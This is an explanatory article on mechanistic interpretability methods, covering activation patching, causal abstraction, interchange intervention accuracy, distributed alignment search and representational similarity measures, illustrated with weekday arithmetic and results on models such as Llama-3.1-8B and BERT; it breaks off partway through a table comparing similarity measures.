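# Causal abstraction and representational geometry: testing what a neural network computes and how its representations are shaped

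## Activations, probes and interventions: the background

Causal abstraction and representational geometry are two methods for finding out how a neural network works. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. These numbers get their meaning from training rather than from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they mean and how the network uses them.

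Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the procedure a network follows, such as "number the days and add", and tests whether changing the network's internal steps has the effects the hypothesis predicts. In an autumn 2025 lecture for *Stanford Guest Lectures*, a series from the interpretability company Goodfire, Atticus Geiger described it as explaining a complex causal system with a simple one. Representational geometry treats each list of activations as a point in space and describes how the points for many inputs are arranged, including which lie close together and whether they fall on a line, a circle or a more complex shape.

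The two methods have separate origins. Causal abstraction grew out of the theory of causality, including the geneticist Sewall Wright's path analysis of 1921 and Judea Pearl's later formal causal models. Researchers were applying it to language networks by about 2020. Representational geometry came from neuroscience, where large recordings let researchers compare whole patterns of brain activity instead of one neuron at a time. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines it by the distances between every pair of response patterns for a set of stimuli. Shuffling the neurons or rotating the whole set of patterns doesn't change those distances, so the same description can apply to a brain and a computer model.

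The running example is the question "What day is three days after Monday?" A person might count on their fingers, picture the week as a ring and step round it, or turn Monday into 1 and add 3. Each method gives Thursday, so the answer doesn't reveal which procedure a person or a network used. Most of the experiments that combine the two methods use Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model that Meta released in 2024. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it correctly answers 92% of weekday questions like this one when the offset is at most seven days. Most of its errors on such calendar and clock questions occur when the answer wraps round to the start of the cycle.

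### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weekday question becomes about eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. A token's place in the sequence is called its token position. The network looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and then keeps one running vector per position. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors hold hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

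Layers then update the vectors one after another; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position to another, and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for position i at layer l as

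h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the running vector, a is the attention output and f is the MLP output.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and does no processing itself. Whatever layer 3 writes into it is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes one input, so the weekday question produces about 250 residual-stream activations. Activations from an unmodified run are called natural activations.

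After the last layer, the network turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. An experimenter can add a cue such as "A:" after the question so that the next token should be a day. The vector at the final position then starts as the entry for a colon, which contains nothing about Monday or three. If the network predicts "Thursday", attention must have carried both pieces of information to that position, or something computed from them at earlier positions.

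The MLP part consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector and passes it through a non-linear function (the simplest one turns negative numbers into zero). The neuron then scales a fixed vector of its own by the result and adds it to the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Each of its layers has roughly 14,000 neurons.

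A linear subspace is the set of all points one can reach by adding up multiples of a few chosen directions. If a vector of three numbers is a point in a room, with one corner of the floor as the zero point, then a straight line through that corner is a one-dimensional subspace and a flat sheet through it is a two-dimensional one. The same definition applies in a space of thousands of dimensions. Projecting an activation onto a subspace means keeping the part that lies in the subspace and dropping the rest.

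Subspaces matter because layers can send different information through the same stream by writing it to different subspaces. A single attention head, one of the units that make up the attention part, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 500th number in the vector to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions and subspaces instead.

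### Principal components and linear probes

Activations have too many dimensions to plot directly, so researchers usually reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average from a set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Plotting each activation by its position along the first two or three components keeps as much of the variance as any orthogonal projection onto the same number of dimensions can.

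PCA ranks directions by how much a particular set of activations varies along them, so its results depend on the prompts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave a model the sentence "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock hours and seven weekdays, and collected the activation at the weekday token. The first principal component mostly tracked the hour, with differences between hours accounting for 99% of the variance along it. The weekdays formed a ring in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between weekdays accounted for 96% of the variance. If the prompts had never mentioned the time, the ring would presumably have appeared in the first two components. A direction with high variance also need not be one that later layers use.

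A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. The experimenter collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as which weekday a sentence mentions, and trains the probe on them while keeping the network frozen. For each label, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, w·h + b, and it picks the label with the highest score. If the probe does well on activations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

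Probe accuracies are easy to misread. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that probes extract a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights. He also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who retrained the probe on random labels. Any accuracy the probe still reaches must come from memorising. They call the difference between the accuracy on real labels and on random ones "selectivity", and found that it tends to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones, which is a good reason to start with linear probes.

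Low probe accuracy can be just as misleading. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%, because the network represented the board in terms of whose turn it was.

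A probe can pass every control without showing that the network uses the property the probe finds. As Belinkov explains, researchers train the probe separately from the network, and the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the network later does with the activation. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations of networks trained on these sets. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the network and observe the effect.

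### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that compute each variable from others, except for the inputs, whose values are given. In a small example, air pressure is the input, a barometer's needle follows the pressure, and a storm comes when the pressure is low. Someone who only observes will find that the needle predicts storms very well.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and leaves every other rule in place. Pushing a barometer's needle down to "low" doesn't cause a storm, because the needle doesn't appear in the storm's rule. Lowering the air pressure does cause one, and it moves the needle too. A successful probe is like the observation that the needle predicts storms. The activation it reads may cause the network's answer, as pressure causes the storm, or it may only vary with the real cause, as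 the needle does.

The weekday question also fits a model with three variables: the starting day, the offset and the answer. If we number the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the answer is the starting day plus the offset, minus 7 if the total is above 7. Starting on Monday with an offset of three gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is Thursday. If we then set the starting day to Tuesday by hand and leave the offset alone, the answer becomes 5, which is Friday. The model thus makes a definite prediction about what an intervention will do, and we can check such a prediction inside a network.

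### Activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention on a network. The experimenter overwrites an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general procedure, which for the weekday question would go like this:

1. Run the network on "What day is three days after Tuesday?" and save its activations. This is the source run.
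2. Run it on "What day is three days after Monday?", but at one chosen layer and position replace the activation with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the scores for "Friday" and "Thursday" with those from an unpatched run.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the output moves from Thursday to Friday, the patched activation carried the starting day in a form that the later layers use. Because the two prompts differ only in the starting day, the experiment does not show where the network represents "three", or where it represents that the answer should be a day. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the network that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that process the language.

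The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If the answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A works and corrupting A appears harmless. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. Researchers have disabled an attention head and found that a backup head compensated for it, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

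*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion parameters, found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretability results. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompts used in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, but in causal abstraction the intervention is paired with a causal model that predicts the new output.

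### Concepts as directions

Patching a whole activation swaps everything in it at once. To be more precise than that, one needs some idea of how a single concept sits inside the vector, and most work has relied on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the distance along the direction gives the strength of the concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the standard version as a sum,

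x = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + …

where x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction nearly at right angles to the others, and each f is the strength of one concept on the current input, usually zero.

Early evidence for linear representation came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". A better-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the activation along it, the model wrote more about the bridge. It is less clear how far the pattern generalises. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They argue that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset, which seems right given the Othello result.

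They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Researchers have found evidence against the strong version, including circles for weekdays and months, spirals for numbers, and, in an older type of network, concentric shells for token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that many concepts behave like directions over a useful range of strengths.

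A circular representation of the weekdays still lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace, so PCA and linear probes can find it. But we can no longer treat the weekday as a single quantity that varies along a line, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle. A probe may not reveal this problem. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that one can decode a quantity such as the mean of a model's output distribution locally even when the representation curves substantially overall.

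### Shape and role

Representational geometry studies the shape of a network's representations, while causal abstraction studies their role in its computation. If a network represents the weekdays as a ring, geometric questions include whether the days are evenly spaced and whether the points between them mean anything. The causal question is whether and how the network uses the ring. An answer to one kind of question can be a poor guide to the other. For example, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how the language model Qwen compares two numbers. The numbers have an underlying curved structure, but interventions showed that linear representations of them play a causal part in the comparison.

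Studies disagree about whether models use the weekday ring to calculate. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that both use the ring to add an offset to the starting day. Feucht and colleagues also found the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, at the token that names the starting day. But they could not reliably find a ring at the final position, in the layer where the network combines the day with the offset.

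## Testing whether a network realises a causal model

Activation patching can show that an activation affects a network's answer. Causal abstraction is a harder test, in which the experimenter first writes down a causal model of the task. The network passes only if swapping its activations produces the answers that the causal model predicts.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imagined network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The network might add all three in one step, or add the first two and then the third. Their hypothesis, slightly simplified, is a causal model with one intermediate variable:

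S1 = x + y

output = S1 + z

The experimenter also has to guess where the network holds S1, for example in a group of neurons in a middle layer.

### An interchange intervention step by step

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while replacing some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. For example, the base could be [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6].

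1. Run the causal model on the source. This gives S1 = 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the causal model on the base, but set S1 to 9 by hand. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
3. Patch the chosen neurons' activations from the network's source run into its base run.
4. Compare the network's output with 14.

If the output isn't 14, its value can help us work out what went wrong. An output of 9 is the base's sum, so the swap had no effect. An output of 15 is the source's sum, which suggests that the swap also carried z across. If the neurons held only x, we would expect 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and if they held only y, 1 + 5 + 5 = 11.

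One match is weak evidence, since a network could produce 14 for some other reason. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis predicts an output for every pair.

### The exact definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the relation for any two causal models. The low-level model L is the network. Its variables are the numbers in its activations, and its rules are the arithmetic that computes each number from earlier ones. The high-level model H is the hypothesis, here the two-step sum.

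An alignment map connects the two models, and it has two parts:

- It assigns a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable. The groups don't overlap, and any low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the hypothesis go into a leftover group.
- For each group, it has a function that turns the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. The function for S1 would turn one pattern of neuron activity into 9 and another into 4.

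Together these functions translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the causal model. Call this translation τ. The map also gives a translation of interventions, ω, under which overwriting the neurons with the pattern for 9 becomes "set S1 to 9". The causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the network that has such a translation,

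τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i))

where Solve means the values that all the variables take once the model has run. For the left side, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. For the right side, one translates the intervention and runs the causal model. The two results must agree on the intermediate variables as well as on the output.

Constructive abstraction is a special case of a more general relation called exact transformation, which keeps the equation but allows any translation τ, including one that doesn't divide the low-level variables into separate groups. The translations must still cover every state and intervention of the high-level model, and if one network intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

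The distinction matters because a single neuron can help represent several variables at once, in which case no division of the neurons into separate groups will work. *Causal Abstraction* solves this by first describing the activations in new coordinates, for example by rotating them, and then looking for a constructive abstraction among those coordinates. A rotation loses no information, so the rotated network is an exact transformation of the original.

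Geiger and colleagues also prove that any alignment map amounts to three simple operations. In the example, the operations are to ignore the neurons in the leftover group, treat the S1 neurons as a single vector, and then group all vectors that stand for the same sum into one value.

Experimenters don't know in advance which pattern of activity stands for 9, so they get the translation from ordinary runs. The pattern the neurons show on [4, 5, 6] counts as 9, because S1 is 9 in the causal model on that input. If [1, 3, 5] produced the same pattern, that pattern would have to stand for both 9 and 4, and the abstraction would fail. A pattern that no input produces has no translation, so the test covers only swaps between natural activations.

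For a small enough network, researchers can check every case. *Causal Abstraction* includes a network with hand-written weights for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources. The example's code confirms that the equation holds for all of them. A network trained on a realistic task is unlikely to satisfy the equation in every case, so researchers need a measure of how close it comes.

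### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For N pairs of base and source,

IIA = (number of pairs where the two outputs match) / N

Here is an invented set of five pairs for the three-number sum:

| Base | Source | Causal model's prediction | Network's output | Match |
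|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 14 | yes |
| [2, 2, 1] | [3, 6, 4] | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 | yes |
| [0, 5, 2] | [7, 1, 3] | 8 + 2 = 10 | 10 | yes |
| [4, 1, 7] | [2, 3, 0] | 5 + 7 = 12 | 12 | yes |
| [6, 2, 3] | [1, 1, 9] | 2 + 3 = 5 | 11 | no |

The IIA is 4/5, or 80%. But in the fourth pair S1 is 5 for both inputs, so the predicted output is the base's own sum, and swapping irrelevant neurons would also have matched it. Without that pair, the IIA is 3/4, or 75%.

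The score should also be compared with chance. There are 28 possible sums, from 0 to 27, so guessing at random would match about 3.6% of the time. A swap that does nothing would match 6.7% of the time, because that is how often two random inputs have the same S1. If the task has two equally common answers, chance is about 50%. An IIA of 60% would therefore be far above chance for the sum but only slightly above it for a yes-or-no question.

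IIA is one way to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Causal Abstraction* defines a family of such measures, each of which requires three choices: how to score the difference between the two models' results, which interventions to sample, and how to combine the scores into one number. IIA scores each output as right or wrong and averages the scores.

These choices can change the conclusion. One worked example in *Causal Abstraction* reduces to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. The results differ by 10 whenever there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Geiger and colleagues use the average error, 4.5. The exact-match rate would be 55%, and the maximum error would be 10.

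### The 2021 study of natural language inference

The main early demonstration of the method was on natural language inference, where a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used template sentences full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm generated the correct labels by working out how matching words relate, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences.

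The researchers took BERT, a transformer already trained on general text, and trained it further on this task. They compared it with a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence in both directions, which they trained from scratch. On the hardest test set, BERT reached 88.5% accuracy and the BiLSTM 46.3%. One might guess from these results that BERT had learned something like the tree.

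To test this, the researchers took one node of the tree at a time, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. For each one, they built a causal model that computes the relation and uses it to reach the final answer. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs, and swapped whole activations at a range of layers and token positions.

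They summarised the results with a graph rather than a simple average. They drew a dot for each example and joined two examples if the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. Then they looked for the largest clique, a set in which every example is joined to every other. Within a clique, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network. To rule out trivial successes like the fourth pair in the table, they required the clique to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer.

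For almost every node of the tree, the causal model held for BERT on a substantial subset of the examples, but for the BiLSTM only on much smaller subsets. The best location for the object noun phrases was the fourth layer, at the premise's object adjective. Linear probes found the same relation at nearly every location the researchers tried, while the swaps worked at only a few.

This is decent evidence that BERT used some of these relations on some inputs, but it isn't evidence that BERT ran the whole tree, because each causal model contained just one of the relations and had its own subset of examples.

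### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole activations or chosen neurons has two drawbacks. There are far too many groups of neurons to try, and the variable may not correspond to any of them.

Suppose that two neurons hold two quantities, a and b, in mixed form:

h1 = (a + b)/√2

h2 = (a − b)/√2

A later layer can recover a as (h1 + h2)/√2 and b as (h1 − h2)/√2, so no information is missing. Suppose the base input has a = 1 and b = 2, and the source input has a = 5 and b = 7. The base activation is then (3, −1)/√2 and the source activation is (12, −2)/√2. We want to replace a with its source value and keep b, so the later layer should recover a = 5 and b = 2.

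Swapping only the first neuron gives (12, −1)/√2, which the later layer decodes as a = 5.5 and b = 6.5. Swapping only the second gives (3, −2)/√2, which it decodes as a = 0.5 and b = 2.5. Swapping both gives the source's values of a and b. An experimenter who can only swap neurons would conclude that the network has no separate representation of a.

An activation's component along the direction r = (1, 1)/√2 is (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals a. It is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so we add 4r to the base activation and get (3, −1)/√2 + (4, 4)/√2 = (7, 3)/√2. The later layer decodes this as a = 5 and b = 2.

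*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a tiny network that computes logical "and". The network answers all four inputs correctly but fails an interchange intervention on a single neuron. When the activations of its two hidden neurons are rotated by 20 degrees, every interchange intervention succeeds.

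In real networks nobody knows the right direction beforehand. The paper's method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds it by training. The thing it trains is a matrix R with one row for each dimension of the activation and k columns. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and they span a k-dimensional subspace. If h_o is the base activation (o for "original") and h_c is the source activation (c for "counterfactual"), the activation after the swap is

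h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The term Rᵀh_c gives the source's k coordinates within the subspace, and Rᵀh_o gives the base's. The outer R turns their difference back into a full-length vector, which we add to the base activation. The part of the base activation at right angles to the subspace does not change. In the two-neuron case, R is the single column r, and the difference is 5 − 1 = 4.

The training goes like this:

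1. Choose a causal model, one of its variables, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Start with a random R.
2. Pick a base and a source, and use the causal model to work out the counterfactual output, such as 14 in the three-number sum.
3. Run the network on both inputs, replace the base activation with h, and finish the base run.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(14), where p(14) is the probability that the network now gives to the answer 14. The loss is zero if the network is certain of 14 and grows as the probability falls.
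5. Adjust R slightly to reduce the loss, keeping its columns orthonormal. The network's own weights don't change.
6. Repeat for many pairs, then measure the IIA, ideally on pairs that played no part in the training.

The number of dimensions, k, is a judgement call. If k is too small, the subspace can't hold the variable. A variable that the network represents as a circle, like the weekdays, needs at least two dimensions. If k is too large, the swap also transfers other information. When k equals the full size of the activation, the formula reduces to h = h_c and DAS becomes ordinary patching. A later variant, boundless DAS, also learns the size of the subspace.

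Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks they had trained on hierarchical equality. In the first layer of a 16-neuron-wide network, the causal model with both equality variables reached an IIA of 88%, 97% and 100% with interventions of size one, two and eight. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, where chance is 50%. A rival causal model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, reached at most 55% in any layer. These results are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they may be slightly too high.

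A search this flexible might find a good subspace by luck. To control for this, the paper's researchers also ran DAS on networks with random weights that performed the task at chance. IIA didn't improve in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. The researchers conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviours out of random structure. I would put more weight on the improvement in wide networks than they do, since a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. A high IIA is stronger evidence when the same search fails on a random network. The risk of finding a good subspace by luck grows if the alignment map can be any non-linear function, which a later section covers.

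### What one average hides

Even when IIA is perfect, it can be unclear what a subspace represents. In a second experiment, a BERT model judged entailment between sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The causal model had one variable for whether a "not" was present and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found subspaces for both variables at the ninth layer, with an IIA of 100%.

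The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace to see whether it split into smaller parts. They found that one part held the identity of the first word and another held that of the second, with an IIA of 97–98%. So the subspace stored the two words rather than the entailment itself, which later layers could work out from them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 51%, or chance, which suggests that this network had computed whether the two objects were equal and discarded their identities.

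An intermediate IIA is harder to interpret because failures can be scattered or concentrated. An IIA of 50% on 1,000 inputs could mean that the inputs form two halves, with swaps always working within a half and never between halves, or that each swap works or fails at random. The largest clique would have 500 inputs in the first case and fewer than a dozen in the second.

If a causal model holds on only some inputs, a second one may hold on the rest. For instance, a network could add x and y first on some inputs, and y and z first on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger proposed in 2025 combining several causal models to describe a network more accurately. However, each extra model makes the overall hypothesis easier to satisfy.

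Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the clique idea into a general way of finding out where a hypothesis works. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find the best available alignment, by DAS or by plain patching.
3. Join inputs whose swaps succeed in both directions, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. These are the well-explained regions, or "buckets".
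4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, to check that the division isn't an accident of the sample.

In the first experiment, GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, was trained on a logic puzzle until it was 99.7% accurate. The puzzle's answer is "true" if conditions o1 and o2 both hold or if o3 holds. The starting hypothesis contained only the final answer. DAS found a good match at the last position, as expected, and a partial match earlier on, with an IIA of about 78%.

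Bucketing explained the partial match. "o1 and o2" was always false in one bucket, where the answer therefore depended only on o3, and always true in the other. The earlier location apparently held o3 rather than the answer. The numbers are consistent with this, since a location that held only o3 would score about 81% on random pairs. Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the causal model as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered o1 as a further component. The result also ruled out another formula with identical outputs, "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

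In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, read a list of ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model first works out the statement's position in the list and then fetches the answer from there. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The inputs that the hypothesis explained well were mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and it did poorly on those in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position by hand.

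A classifier that used only the statement's position selected inputs on which IIA was 90%. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and selected inputs on which IIA was 98%. Position therefore explains much, but not all, of where the hypothesis holds.

In the third test, the most discouraging for DAS, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about cities and tried to isolate a city's language from its country, continent and time zone. They used a version of DAS that also penalises changes to the other attributes. The IIA on new examples was 14.3%. Bucketing produced dense groups of mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. Cities with other languages fell into a group where swaps mostly failed.

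However, the 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. If every city in a bucket has the same language, the causal model predicts that swapping the language changes nothing, so a swap with no effect passes the test. The "true" bucket in the logic puzzle has the same problem, because every answer in it is "true". The list experiment avoids this because its well-explained bucket contains several different positions. It would be worth combining this method with the 2021 requirement that some swaps in a group should change the answer.

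The method also needs a reasonable starting hypothesis. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large well-explained regions to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Testing the metrics on systems with known answers

Nobody knows the correct causal model of a trained language model, so there is nothing to check a metric's scores against. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore collected ten systems whose high-level explanations are already known. They include a gas of simulated particles that follows the gas laws, simulated predators and prey that follow a standard population equation, and the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor simulated down to its transistors. For each system, they built the alignment map by hand and then altered the explanation in controlled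 ways to make it wrong. A good metric should give the valid explanation a low error and the altered ones a high error.

Of more than thirty metrics tested on the benchmark, only those based on interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones. The others included metrics that compare only outputs and metrics that measure information or similarity between representations.

The researchers then built six harder cases, in which the broken explanation looks the same as the valid one under observation or fails only under particular interventions. They ran each case 100 times and tested whether a metric's scores differed significantly between the two versions. IIA detected two of the six failures.

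One reason is that IIA compares only the final outputs, so an error in an intermediate variable can go unnoticed. Another is that a hypothesis implies that the low-level variables it leaves out don't matter, and an ordinary interchange intervention never tests this.

Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It is the average, over sampled interventions, of

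D(result in the causal model, translated result in the low-level system)

where D measures the distance between the two results. CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it can intervene on several variables at once. It also sometimes overwrites the leftover variables with random values and counts any resulting change as an error. CAE detected all six failures. Without the check on leftover variables, it missed two.

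It also took little compute in most of these systems, where about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation almost every time. The number needed depends on how rare the error is. To measure this, the researchers used transformers whose weights a compiler had set to rank the items in a list. They tested a false explanation that goes wrong only when the first item is the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5 × ℓ interventions, and the size of the transformer made little difference.

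These results are a good reason to distrust a high IIA on its own, but they may not fully apply to language models. The only neural network among the ten systems is the compiled transformer, which was not trained. Overwriting the leftover variables with noise, which is harmless in a logic circuit, would also give a trained network activations unlike any natural ones, and this might change the output even if the explanation were right. In one of the six cases, the noise made the valid explanation look worse than it was.

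CAE also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map could pass, and that their safeguards reduce this risk but don't remove it.

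## Measuring the shape of representations

Distributed alignment search can find a plane that holds the starting day, but it doesn't show how the seven days are arranged within that plane. They might form an even ring, a squashed ring or an irregular scatter, and IIA could be perfect in each case. To describe the arrangement, researchers fit curves to the activations, measure the distances between them, or test them for repeating patterns.

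### Comparing two sets of activations

Suppose that four words produce these invented activations in a layer with only two neurons: cat (0, 0), dog (3, 0), bus (3, 4) and car (0, 4). Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, begins with the distance between every pair of activations,

D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where xᵢ is the activation for input i and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The distances form a dissimilarity matrix:

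| | cat | dog | bus | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| bus | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| car | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The experimenter computes another matrix for a different network or a brain, using the same inputs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair of inputs once. The two systems can have different numbers of neurons because each matrix has one row per input.

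Rotating all the activations, or shifting them by the same vector, leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged. Doubling the activations doubles every distance, which doesn't affect the correlation between two sets of distances. But which changes leave RSA's result the same depends on the choice of distance, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures. A common alternative to straight-line distance is one minus the correlation between two activation patterns, which a rotation can change.

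Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be a matrix of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, let Y be the same for the other network, and subtract each column's average. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ now means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from taking the dot product of every pair of activations within each network, reading the two resulting tables as long vectors, and computing the cosine of the angle between them. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change under rotation or uniform scaling. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used metrics for comparing networks with different architectures and training. An early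 use was to match up the layers of networks trained from different random starting weights.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It takes a weighted sum of the neurons in each network and chooses the weights, w and v, so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. The usual score is the average correlation across the pairs. This score stays the same under any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others.

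Procrustes distance is stricter. It rotates (or reflects) one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*)

where ‖ ‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is zero if a rotation makes the two sets identical. Scaling does change it, unless the experimenter first brings both sets to the same overall size. Researchers have used the same alignment step to track how the vector for a word changes between periods.

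The differences between the measures are easiest to see when we use each one to compare the four-word activations with three altered copies. One copy is rotated, one is doubled in size, and one is stretched so that the 3-by-4 rectangle becomes 12 by 5.

| Measure | Rotated | Doubled | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances) | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
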